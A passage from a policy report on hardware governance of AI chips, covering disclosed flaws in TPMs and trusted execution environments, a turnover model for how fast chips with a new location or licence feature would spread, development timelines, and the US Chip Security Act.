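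The same study found that makers reported such flaws incompletely. Some did not state clearly which versions were affected, and Nuvoton, another TPM maker, had timing leaks that nobody had reported. The public certification documents did not mention changes made in response to known flaws, so a buyer could not use them to identify a repaired chip.

### EUCLEAK: the same flaw, repairable or not

In September 2024 NinjaLab, a French security laboratory, disclosed a flaw called EUCLEAK in another part of Infineon's cryptographic library. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. An attacker with physical access to the device, expensive equipment and technical skill can copy its secret key.

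As far as NinjaLab knew, the flaw affected every version of the library and every Infineon security chip that used it, including TPMs. Electronic passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars also contain Infineon chips, but NinjaLab had not tested the attack on those products.

The flaw affected Yubico's YubiKey 5 security keys, which had been on sale since September 2018 and whose firmware could not, by design, be changed after sale. In *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024), Yubico argues that an update mechanism can introduce new vulnerabilities. NinjaLab reported the flaw to Yubico on 19 April 2024, and on 21 May Yubico began shipping keys with its own cryptographic library in place of Infineon's. A month is too short to write and test such a library, so Yubico had probably begun the change before it heard of the flaw.

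Keys already sold stayed vulnerable. Yubico had offered affected customers an optional replacement after ROCA, but this time it rated the risk as moderate and did not start a replacement programme. It advised customers to keep hold of their keys and to cancel a lost one promptly. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) reports the same flaw in older versions of the company's security keys.

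Infineon's TPMs fared better because their firmware can be updated. Infineon had a patch for its library by September 2024, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not yet passed certification. By March 2025, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025) listed repaired firmware for the TPMs and repaired libraries for three newer families of Infineon chips. It listed none for the oldest family, which dates from around 2010, and noted that Infineon had made no public statement.

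Unlike ROCA, the flaw did not compromise every key, so a TPM that no attacker had physically examined could keep its existing keys after the update.

### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are harder to repair when the weakness is in the circuits. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on server processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each needed physical access to the server but only cheap equipment. Battering RAM and WireTap defeated Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and Battering RAM also defeated AMD's SEV-SNP. TEE.fail worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory, including those protected by Intel's TDX.

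TEE.fail also recovered attestation keys, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. Because Nvidia's confidential mode depends on a protected virtual machine, the researchers did not need to break into a GPU to undermine the assurance that its work was protected.

Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. Nvidia pointed to physical controls around the servers. Those controls may satisfy a hospital that trusts its cloud provider, but a regulator checking an AI chip has to consider that the company holding the chip may be the attacker.

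Updates can stop some physical attacks. In December 2024 AMD responded to BadRAM, an earlier attack on SEV-SNP, with firmware that checks the memory modules when the server starts. Battering RAM got past such checks because its hardware behaved normally at start-up. Since the processor's memory encryption is built into its circuits, a full fix probably requires new chips.

Firmware TPMs have a similar weakness. Svenda and colleagues describe a 2023 attack, FaulTPM, that exposed everything stored in the firmware TPMs of AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. The attack disturbed the processor's power supply, which new TPM firmware may not be able to prevent.

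### Repair intervals

The intervals below start at the first known private warning to the maker, which was the warning to Infineon for Estonia's cards and the warning to Yubico for Infineon's TPMs in the EUCLEAK case.

| Case | Flaw on sale before warning | Warning to fix | Warning to public disclosure | Repaired in devices in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA, Infineon TPMs | 5 to 13 years | about 6 months | 8.5 months | not published |
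| ROCA, Estonian cards | 2.3 years | 9 months | 7 months | 62% after 14 months |
| TPM-Fail, Intel | up to 6 years | 9 months | 9 months | not published |
| TPM-Fail, STMicroelectronics | not known | 4 months for the chip, over 6 for PCs | 6 months | not published |
| EUCLEAK, YubiKey 5 | about 5.5 years | 1 month, new keys only | 4.5 months | impossible without replacement |
| EUCLEAK, Infineon TPMs | up to 14 years | within 11 months | 4.5 months | not published |
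| TEE.fail, Intel processors | since first sale | none planned at disclosure | about 6 months | none |

Most of the delay in repairing these flaws came before anyone warned the maker. If a flaw goes unnoticed for ten years and the maker then takes nine months to fix it, halving the repair time shortens the total delay by less than 4%. Stricter certification might find flaws sooner, but about 80 evaluations missed the EUCLEAK flaw, and the certification process then delayed its repair.

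### What decides whether a chip can be repaired

A flaw in a chip already in use can be repaired only if the flawed code can be changed. EUCLEAK showed this most clearly, because the flaw was in a library that could be updated in a TPM but not in a YubiKey. Yubico's objection to updates is reasonable, since anyone who steals the maker's signing key could use the update mechanism to install malicious firmware. Secure Boot's revocations depend on a similar mechanism. But a maker that rules out updates relies on its first version having no serious flaw.

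The keys must also be replaceable. An owner can make a new BitLocker key in minutes, but a new attestation key needs a certificate from the maker before anyone else will trust it. Yubico warned that an attacker who recovered a security key's attestation key could make a fake that passed as genuine. If an attacker stole an AI chip's attestation key, new firmware alone would not help, because the attacker could keep signing false reports with the stolen key. The maker would have to revoke that key and have a trustworthy way to give the chip a new one.

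Finally, the owner has to install the fix. Suppose a maker finds a flaw in a million AI chips and can offer a fix for 80% of them. If owners install it on 62% of those chips, the rate at which Estonians updated their cards, 496,000 of the million chips are repaired. Estonia reached that rate with a deadline, a free update that many people could install at home, and a card that stopped working online until its holder acted.

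In all these cases the flaw threatened the owner, who therefore had a reason to fix it. An owner who wanted to evade a location check or an operating licence would rather leave the flaw unfixed. A regulator could copy Estonia and reject reports from unrepaired chips, but a smuggled chip would probably not be reporting.

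## How fast AI chips with a new feature would replace those without it

Once every new device has a security feature, the share of installed devices with that feature rises as owners replace old devices and as the total stock grows. For PCs, the increase comes almost entirely from replacement, but the world's AI computing power is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, chips with a new feature would supply half of it about seven months after the first sale and nine-tenths after about two years, when about two-thirds of the older computing power would still be running. That remainder matters for some rules on AI chips. Designing a feature into silicon can also take several years before the first sale.

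### The turnover formula

Suppose a stock has size *K* on the day makers start putting a feature in every new device. The stock grows at a steady rate *g*, and owners retire devices at a steady rate *d*. Both are continuous rates, so a stock that doubles every year has *g* = ln 2, or 0.69. After *t* years:

1. Owners still use *K* × exp(−*dt*) of the old devices.
2. The whole stock, old and new, has grown to *K* × exp(*gt*).
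3. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the share without the feature, exp(−(*g* + *d*)*t*).

All other devices have the feature, so

*installed share* = 1 − exp(−(*g* + *d*)*t*)

The share reaches half after 0.69 / (*g* + *d*) years and 90% after 2.30 / (*g* + *d*) years.

If the retirement rate *d* is 0.2 a year, the average device lasts five years. In a PC stock that does not grow, the share with the new feature then reaches 50% in about 3.5 years and 90% in about 11.5. For TPM 2.0, counting from Microsoft's 2016 rule, the formula gives 65% in October 2021 and 76% in September 2023. Lansweeper's scans found about half on the first date and 75% on the second.

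The formula assumes that a one-year-old device is as likely to go as a seven-year-old one. At the other extreme, every device lasts exactly *L* years, and until year *L*

*installed share* = (1 − exp(−*gt*)) / (1 − exp(−*gL*))

If the number of devices in use stays constant, the share with the new feature is *t* / *L*, where *t* is the number of years since all new devices began to include it and *L* is the fixed life of a device. If every PC lasts exactly five years, the share reaches 50% in 2.5 years and 90% in 4.5.

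### How fast the AI chip stock is growing

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every 10 months. Its later estimate, which included other makers' chips, was 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). The latest figure, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, is 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubling every nine months. It is lower partly because it leaves out 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI.

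The 2.5-fold figure is the growth in quarterly sales, while *g* in the formula is the growth of the whole stock. The two rates converge when sales grow steadily. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, this unit measures a chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so 2.5 is a reasonable value for *g*.

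The table uses *d* = 0.2 throughout.

| Stock | Growth a year | Half have the feature | 90% have it | Old stock still running at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | none | 3.5 years | 11.5 years | 10% |
| AI computing power, older Nvidia estimate | 2.3-fold | 8 months | 2.2 years | 64% |
| AI computing power, trend since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 6 months | 1.7 years | 72% |
| AI computing power, latest estimate | 2.5-fold | 7 months | 2.1 years | 66% |
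| AI chips, counted singly | 1.6-fold | 12 months | 3.4 years | 50% |

The last row grows more slowly because new chips are more powerful than old ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing 1.6-fold. The row is based on the assumption that the whole stock of AI chips follows the same pattern. An inspector who picked chips at random after two years would therefore find a larger share without the feature than the computing power figures suggest.

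Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag from sale to operation is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. If the table counted only chips in operation, each milestone would come three to six months later.

### How long AI chips last

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives AI chips a typical lifespan of three to six years. SpaceDaily reported in December 2025 that critics of the industry's accounts put it at two or three years, while Nvidia defended four to six. The article also cited a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. Experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) thought a chip could train large language models for 18 months to three years and then do lighter work for several more years.

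Most of this disagreement is about money, since an owner may retire a chip that still works. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that an H100 becomes nearly worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. The chip draws up to 700 watts, and the equipment around it roughly doubles that. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running one would cost about 11 cents an hour. An owner who has already paid for the chip gains by keeping it on if an hour's work sells for more than that. An owner with limited power might still replace it early with a more efficient model.

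Princeton CITP saw signs of weak demand in the rental market in late 2025. But by May 2026, Epoch AI was reporting that rental prices had risen about 30% that year, which would encourage owners to keep old chips. Goedecke, a blogger, collects examples of old chips still in use. Google has said that its eight-year-old TPUs are fully used, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which date from 2020. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last a long time, but their claims are specific.

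An average lifespan of three to six years corresponds to a *d* between 0.33 and 0.17. With 2.5-fold growth, the 90% milestone would come after 1.8 years if chips last three years on average, and after 2.1 years if they last six. Lifespan has a larger effect on how much of the old chips' computing power would still be running at that point, which is 54% with a three-year average life and 70% with a six-year one.

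### What a 90% share leaves behind

If every AI chip sold since the start of 2026 had a new location feature, nine-tenths of the world's computing power, projected at about 132 million H100-equivalents, would have it by early 2028. The other 13 million would be left over from the 20 million sold before 2026. They would have almost eight times the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

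Even 13 million may be too low. If every chip lasted exactly five years, more than 18 million of the 20 million would remain after two years, because most chips in such a fast-growing stock are young.

The share of computing power that has the feature matters for rules that restrict how chips without it can be used. For example, a government could forbid companies from renting out AI chips that cannot prove their location. At a 50% share, the rule would take half the world's computing power off the rental market. At 90%, it would affect far fewer lawful owners, and an unverified chip would stand out more to inspectors. FACEIT could require Secure Boot and a TPM with little disruption because 95% of its players already used them. Share also matters to a government that mainly wants to keep smugglers from matching the largest AI companies, whose computing power grows every year.

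The absolute amount of unverified computing matters if a fixed quantity is enough to break a rule. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a ban on training runs above a certain size. A data centre would show compliance by accounting for enough of its chips' work that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together.

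The numbers needed are small compared with the stock. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that EU law presumes high-impact capabilities in a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Working at 40% of that speed, 5,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ in about two months:

10²⁵ / (5,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 5 million seconds

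The 13 million H100-equivalents without the feature could do this about 2,600 times over in the same two months. A 90% share would therefore do little to enforce a limit of that size, and governments would need other ways to check the older chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors and security cameras, which need no new hardware. They also describe a secure processor placed beside an AI chip in a tamper-detecting enclosure. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. This would reduce the number of unverified chips.

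### Slow starts, holdouts and slower growth

Each row below changes one assumption from a baseline of 2.5-fold growth and *d* = 0.2. The last column compares the computing power of chips without the feature at the 90% milestone with the amount on the first day.

| Change | Half have the feature | 90% have it | Computing power without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 2.1 years | 66% |
| Makers add the feature gradually over a year | 14 months | 2.6 years | 109% |
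| 5% of new computing power never gets it | 8 months | 2.6 years | 112% |
| Only Nvidia adopts it, with 60% of sales | 19 months | never | – |
| Resale doubles the average life to ten years | 8 months | 2.3 years | 80% |
| Every chip lasts exactly five years | 9 months | 2.4 years | 92% |
| Spending on chips stops growing | 9 months | 3.4 years | 51% |

**Gradual start.** A new generation of chips does not replace the previous one in a day. Blackwell made up about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of its data-centre computing revenue in the next, according to Epoch AI, but Nvidia was still selling the older Hopper chips late that year. If the share of new computing power with the feature rises evenly from zero to 100% over *R* years, then from year *R* onwards

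*share without the feature* = exp(−*kt*) × (exp(*kR*) − 1) / (*kR*), where *k* = *g* + *d*

For a one-year ramp, the second factor is 1.84. After 2.6 years, chips without the feature provide more total computing power than on the first day, because makers add more of these chips during the ramp than owners retire over the whole period.

A feature's share of installed computing power can't stay above its share of new sales for long. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon accounting for much of the rest, so a feature that only Nvidia adopted would stall at around 60%. A US mandate might also fail to reach chips that Chinese companies such as Huawei make for their home market. About 10% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

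Epoch AI found some evidence that growth in AI chip sales is still slowing, but it was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after 2026. If spending stayed flat, it would still buy about 30% more computing power each year, because AI chips have been getting more cost-effective at that rate. The half-way point would hardly move, since a year's sales at the current rate already exceed the existing stock, but the 90% milestone would come more than a year later.

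**Smuggling and resale.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about a third of China's stock but about 3% of the world's, so it barely affects the global share. The formula gives a very different answer for smugglers' own chips. Once every new chip has a feature that smugglers cannot defeat, their stock of chips without it stops growing, so *g* drops out of the formula. With *d* = 0.2, half of those chips would still be running after 3.5 years and a tenth after 11.5, as in the PC example.

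Resale could slow that decline further. When cloud companies replace their H100s, some of the old chips may reach buyers who want to avoid the feature, and buyers who can't get anything newer might run them long after other owners would have scrapped them. However, Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled in 2025 were split about evenly between Blackwell and the older H100. If buyers of smuggled chips keep wanting the newest models, they will have to buy ones with the feature.

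## How early work on AI chip governance features would have to start

If a government wants a new circuit in nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power by January 2035, chipmakers would have to start work on it between October 2026 and December 2029, judging by how long earlier features took. A firmware feature for existing chips takes about one to three years, but attackers can defeat it more easily than a circuit. Published estimates range from one year to more than eight, partly because they cover different kinds of feature and stop at different milestones. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act. Its first deadline falls one year after enactment, which is too soon for new circuits.

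### Counting back from the date of need

The date of need is the day on which a rule has to work. Counting back from it, six stages come first:

1. **Activation.** Someone writes the software, runs a service that checks the chips and decides what happens to those that fail. Nvidia needed 23 months from announcing the H100 to releasing production software for its confidential mode.
2. **Turnover.** At the current growth rate, chips with a new feature supply nine-tenths of AI computing power after 2.1 years.
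3. **Production ramp.** If makers take a year to move all their production to the new chips, the 2.1 years become 2.6.
4. **Attack testing.** Outside specialists try to break the feature. Flaws in certified security chips have gone unreported for five to 14 years, so a year of testing would find some flaws but not all.
5. **Design.** Nvidia and Microsoft began joint work on confidential GPUs in 2020, about two years before the H100's announcement. Arm's confidential computing design took 4.4 years from specification to the first server chip.
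6. **Specification.** The first TPM and SPDM specifications each took 15 months from the start of joint work. A single company might need only six.

The table turns these intervals into months for three routes. The low figures assume that almost nothing goes wrong.

| Stage | Firmware on existing chips | Module added to the board | New silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3–12 | 6–15 | 6–15 |
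| Design | 6–12 | 12–24 | 24–53 |
| Attack testing before release | 0–6 | 0–12 | 0 |
| Reaching 90% of computing power | 3–6 | 12 | 31 |
| **Total months** | **12–36** | **30–63** | **61–99** |

The firmware column starts from Petrie's best case of 12 months for a licence check. Its last stage is optimistic, because Estonia took five months to update 62% of its identity cards and had to threaten to cut off the rest.

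Scher and Thiergart suggest fitting a module with a secure processor beside existing AI chips. An enclosure around them could destroy the chip if someone breaks in to copy the module's secret key. They expect the module to be ready sooner than a new AI chip because its processor can be slow and simple, which makes it easier to secure and mass-produce. But someone has to fit it by hand, so it can be added only to chips that inspectors can find.

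A company is unlikely to hold back a finished AI chip for a year of testing, so testers would have to work on prototypes or on chips already for sale.

The next table gives the latest start date for each of three example dates, with the longer schedule first in each cell and the shorter second. The last column gives completion dates, with the shorter schedule first. New silicon has two rows because a rule that covers only new exports requires the feature to be on sale, not in most chips in use.

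| Route | Needed January 2028 | Needed January 2030 | Needed January 2035 | Ready if work starts January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Jan 2025 – Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jan 2032 – Jan 2034 | Jan 2028 – Jan 2030 |
| Added module | Oct 2022 – Jul 2025 | Oct 2024 – Jul 2027 | Oct 2029 – Jul 2032 | Jul 2029 – Apr 2032 |
| New silicon, on sale | May 2022 – Jul 2025 | May 2024 – Jul 2027 | May 2029 – Jul 2032 | Jul 2029 – Sep 2032 |
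| New silicon, 90% of computing power | Oct 2019 – Dec 2022 | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | Oct 2026 – Dec 2029 | Feb 2032 – Apr 2035 |

Firmware is the only route that could still be ready by 2028, and only if work starts almost immediately and goes well. There is still time for firmware to be ready by 2030. An added module or a new chip could also be ready by 2030 if work starts by the middle of 2027, but it's too late for new silicon to reach 90% of computing power by then. All the routes are still possible for 2035, although on the longer schedule work on new silicon should already have begun.

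Chipmakers may be further along than these dates suggest. AMD was designing its protected virtual machines before it announced them, and a company could be doing the same with a governance feature. Extending an existing design is also quicker than starting a new one.

### Which stages can overlap

Activation is the easiest stage to overlap with the others. Linux developers finished the code for running inside Intel's TDX virtual machines seven months before the first TDX chip went on sale. A regulator could likewise build its checking service while engineers design the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen servers for timing messages to chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

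Attack testing can also start early if researchers work on existing hardware. CNAS suggested a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips. The results would arrive before designers had settled the next chip's design, when changes are still cheap.

Other stages have to happen in order. Engineers can't finish a circuit until they know what it must do, and the installed base can't start to turn over before the first sale. The new silicon schedule would take almost three years longer if its 12 months of testing and 23 months of activation didn't overlap with other stages.

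### What the published estimates include

| Estimate | Feature | Years | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Hardened security in AI chips | 1.5–4 | Development only |
| Scher and Thiergart | Operating licences in firmware | 1–3 | Design and implementation |
| Scher and Thiergart | Location check by an added processor | 2–3 | Development, production and retrofitting |
| Scher and Thiergart | Full version of the added module | 2–5 | Design and implementation |
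| Scher and Thiergart | New AI chips with stronger security | over 3 | Development and turnover |
| Ansari | Mechanisms that a treaty would most need | 6–8 or more | Development and four years of deployment |

The longest estimate, Ansari's "6 to 8+" years, is based on the CNAS report. Ansari took the report's 18 months to four years for development and added four years for the chips to become widespread, a figure also credited to the report. These add up to 5.5 to 8 years, so "6 to 8+" is rounded up.

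Four years of deployment is longer than the 2.6 years in the schedule above, but the two numbers may measure different things. If an inspector counts individual chips instead of computing power, reaching 90% takes 3.4 years, and a one-year ramp would bring that close to four.

Scher and Thiergart's figures are lower because they assume that governments want the feature as urgently as the United States wanted security after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and that thousands of people can work on it. They call these "very optimistic assumptions" and report low confidence in most of their estimates. They also say only that new chips would take over a year to make up most of the stock. That fits the turnover formula's result for half of computing power, which is 14 months with a gradual ramp, but not its result for 90%.

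Development times for the older features mostly support the upper half of the estimates. Separate chips arrived quickly, with TPMs on sale within about two years of each specification. But protected GPUs took 64 months to go from the Graviton paper to Nvidia's production software, and Arm's design took 53 months to reach a server. Both took longer than the four years CNAS gave as its longest case. None of these products had to withstand an owner who wants to break it, which CNAS considers the main technical challenge, so that part of the estimate has no real precedent.

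Some of the estimates are now old enough to check. If a chipmaker had started when CNAS published its report in January 2024, it would have finished in mid-2025 in the shortest case. No company is known to have sold an AI chip with such a licence, or to have seriously tried. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected location checks based on timing messages to take two to four years. Nvidia announced its location software 13 months later, but the software depends on the owner's cooperation, whereas Scher and Thiergart assumed that the owner might be a hostile state.

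### Where the comparison with older features fails

Security features should spread through AI chips faster than through PCs for two reasons. First, fewer companies are involved. Nvidia alone supplies over 60% of AI computing power, whereas at least five companies had to support Pluton before it could reach most new PCs. Scher and Thiergart add that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could check there that each chip has the feature. Second, the stock of AI chips turns over faster. If the number of PCs in use stayed constant, a feature included in every new PC would take more than a decade to reach 90% of them.

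Other differences point the other way. PC owners sometimes ignored the TPM, but few wanted to attack it. Ansari sorts the attackers that an AI chip might face into three groups:

- **Companies** avoiding costs or reporting rules would mostly alter software or look for mistakes in the licence check. Signed firmware can stop much of this.
- **Well-funded groups** such as smuggling networks could measure a chip's power use to extract keys, or disturb its voltage so that a check fails. The tools are on sale.
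- **States** could cut into a chip and edit its circuits. Doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive, but a state might instead plant a weakness at the factory that affects a whole production run.

Ansari concludes that a chip doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than complying for the first two groups and leaves evidence that inspectors can find if a state attacks it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats its seals and cameras the same way. But this may be too optimistic about the second group. TEE.fail reports extracting attestation keys from server processors with cheap equipment, and a stolen key can be reused repeatedly without opening more chips.

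### The H20 dispute

Governments that buy the chips may distrust the feature before it exists. The H20 is a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. The United States blocked sales of it in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip and to hand over documents. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and claimed that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature.

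Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reportedly asked some suppliers to stop work on it.

China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its security complaint may have been partly a pretext. Still, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act only 11 weeks earlier, and the proposal alone gave China an argument against a chip already on sale.

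This can lengthen the schedule in two ways. Scher and Thiergart's estimate for new chips includes the time needed to convince each side that the other has not planted a backdoor, and a standards body with Chinese members might need longer to agree than the 11 American-led companies behind SPDM. Buyers in a country can also switch to domestic chips, which lowers the feature's share of that country's computing power however quickly Nvidia adopts it. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry.

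Remote shutdown would probably meet more resistance than a location check. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its member states and has no power to switch off their reactors. Petrie and his colleagues have proposed requiring several governments to approve certain uses of a chip, either by majority or unanimously. No one has worked out such a system in detail.

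### What the Chip Security Act requires

Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the House on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

Reports differ on how much the revised bill demands. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from the House committee on China, says the bill requires location verification. ZDNet Korea calls it light regulation that does not force makers to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and that lets some existing security practices count toward compliance. The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, supports ZDNet Korea's account, because the first mechanism it lists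 is a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site.

The bill does not require new circuits at first. By the one-year deadline, the Commerce Department must require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". The rule covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. In the same year, the department must write rules for reporting unapproved chip movements or changes of user, according to ZDNet Korea.

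The department can waive some of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a company could move smuggled chips before a periodic audit and bring them back afterwards, and would prefer random or short-notice inspections. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates federal spending under the bill at $12 million through 2031, which excludes the chipmakers' costs.

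If the bill became law in December 2026, the first deadline would fall in December 2027. Only inspectors, firmware on its fastest schedule or other software could meet it. The department would have until about December 2030 to assess and require the stronger mechanisms. A chipmaker that waited for the department to finish its assessment in December 2028 would have 24 months left, the shortest design time in the schedule above. A chipmaker that began in 2027 would have a much better chance of selling new silicon by the second deadline.

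Even if the work went faster, the act would help the government find a smuggled chip but not disable it (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

**The Chip Security Act in the defence bill.** The House passed its version of the annual defence bill on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to China, and the Trump administration had not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval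 congressional leaders needed to put all three into the final package. Eastland reported that the bills had changed little, but negotiators had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to vote. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, though its deadlines could differ from those in the committee's version.

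### Starting before the need is certain

CNAS argued in 2024 that work should begin before anyone knows whether a government will need the features. It expected that development and deployment would most likely take years, while the risks from AI could become acute within several years. If most chips already had the features, a government could switch them on in an emergency instead of waiting for a new generation of chips.

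Delay also leaves more chips without the feature, and those chips would stay in use for years. The stock of computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, so selling the first chips with the feature two years later would make the amount of computing power without it about six times larger.

Ansari adds a reason to start early that is specific to AI chips. Governments can demand a feature because a few companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios, that advantage fades between about 2032 and 2036 as other countries build factories and developers learn to train models across scattered computers. New silicon started in January 2027 would reach 90% of computing power around the same time, between early 2032 and early 2035. Ansari's dates are a rough guess, and the studies Ansari cites disagree about how far China is behind. If the dates are right, a project that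 starts in 2030 could finish too late.

Chipmakers have little reason to pay for a feature that may never be used. CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise them easier access to certain export markets if they build it. This would cost the government no money, but it would work only if companies believed the next administration would keep the promise.

The objection to starting early is that the first feature may be the wrong one. A licence check with fixed cryptography could become obsolete, as the hash function in TPM 1.2 did. Ansari doubts that the small circuits in Petrie's off-switch design, at about 40,000 transistors each, leave enough room for defences against attacks that manipulate a chip's voltage or measure its power use. If chipmakers had adopted that size as a standard in 2025, they might now be producing millions of chips with weak off-switches.

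A feature can also be secure but measure the wrong thing. Many proposals would count the computation used to train a model, because current rules treat large training runs as a sign of risk. But developers can increasingly improve a model's results by letting it compute longer when it answers a question. A counter designed in 2027 to enforce a training limit could be in nearly every chip by 2035 and miss much of what regulators care about. Ansari also warns that a weak mechanism can create a false sense of security and so delay a better one.

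How long such a mistake takes to fix depends on where it is. A maker can correct firmware in months if owners install the update. A mistake in the circuits can't be corrected until the next generation, perhaps two years later, and corrected chips would then need another 31 months to supply 90% of computing power, more than four and a half years in all. That is a reason to build into the first chips only what firmware cannot add later, such as a secret key for each chip, protection against downgrading and a way to replace stolen keys. Designers could leave the rules themselves to firmware. Scher and Thiergart favour an added module partly because governments would not have to decide in advance what it should enforce.

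Even this smaller set of parts needs testing by people trying to break it. CNAS recommended introducing the features in stages, with the Commerce Department granting export licences according to the chip's security and the risk at its destination. A new feature could go first to countries where inspectors can visit, because a flaw found there would do less damage than one found after a government had relied on the feature in a hostile country. Each stage takes time, so work on a feature needed in the riskiest places by a certain date has to start earlier than the schedule above suggests.
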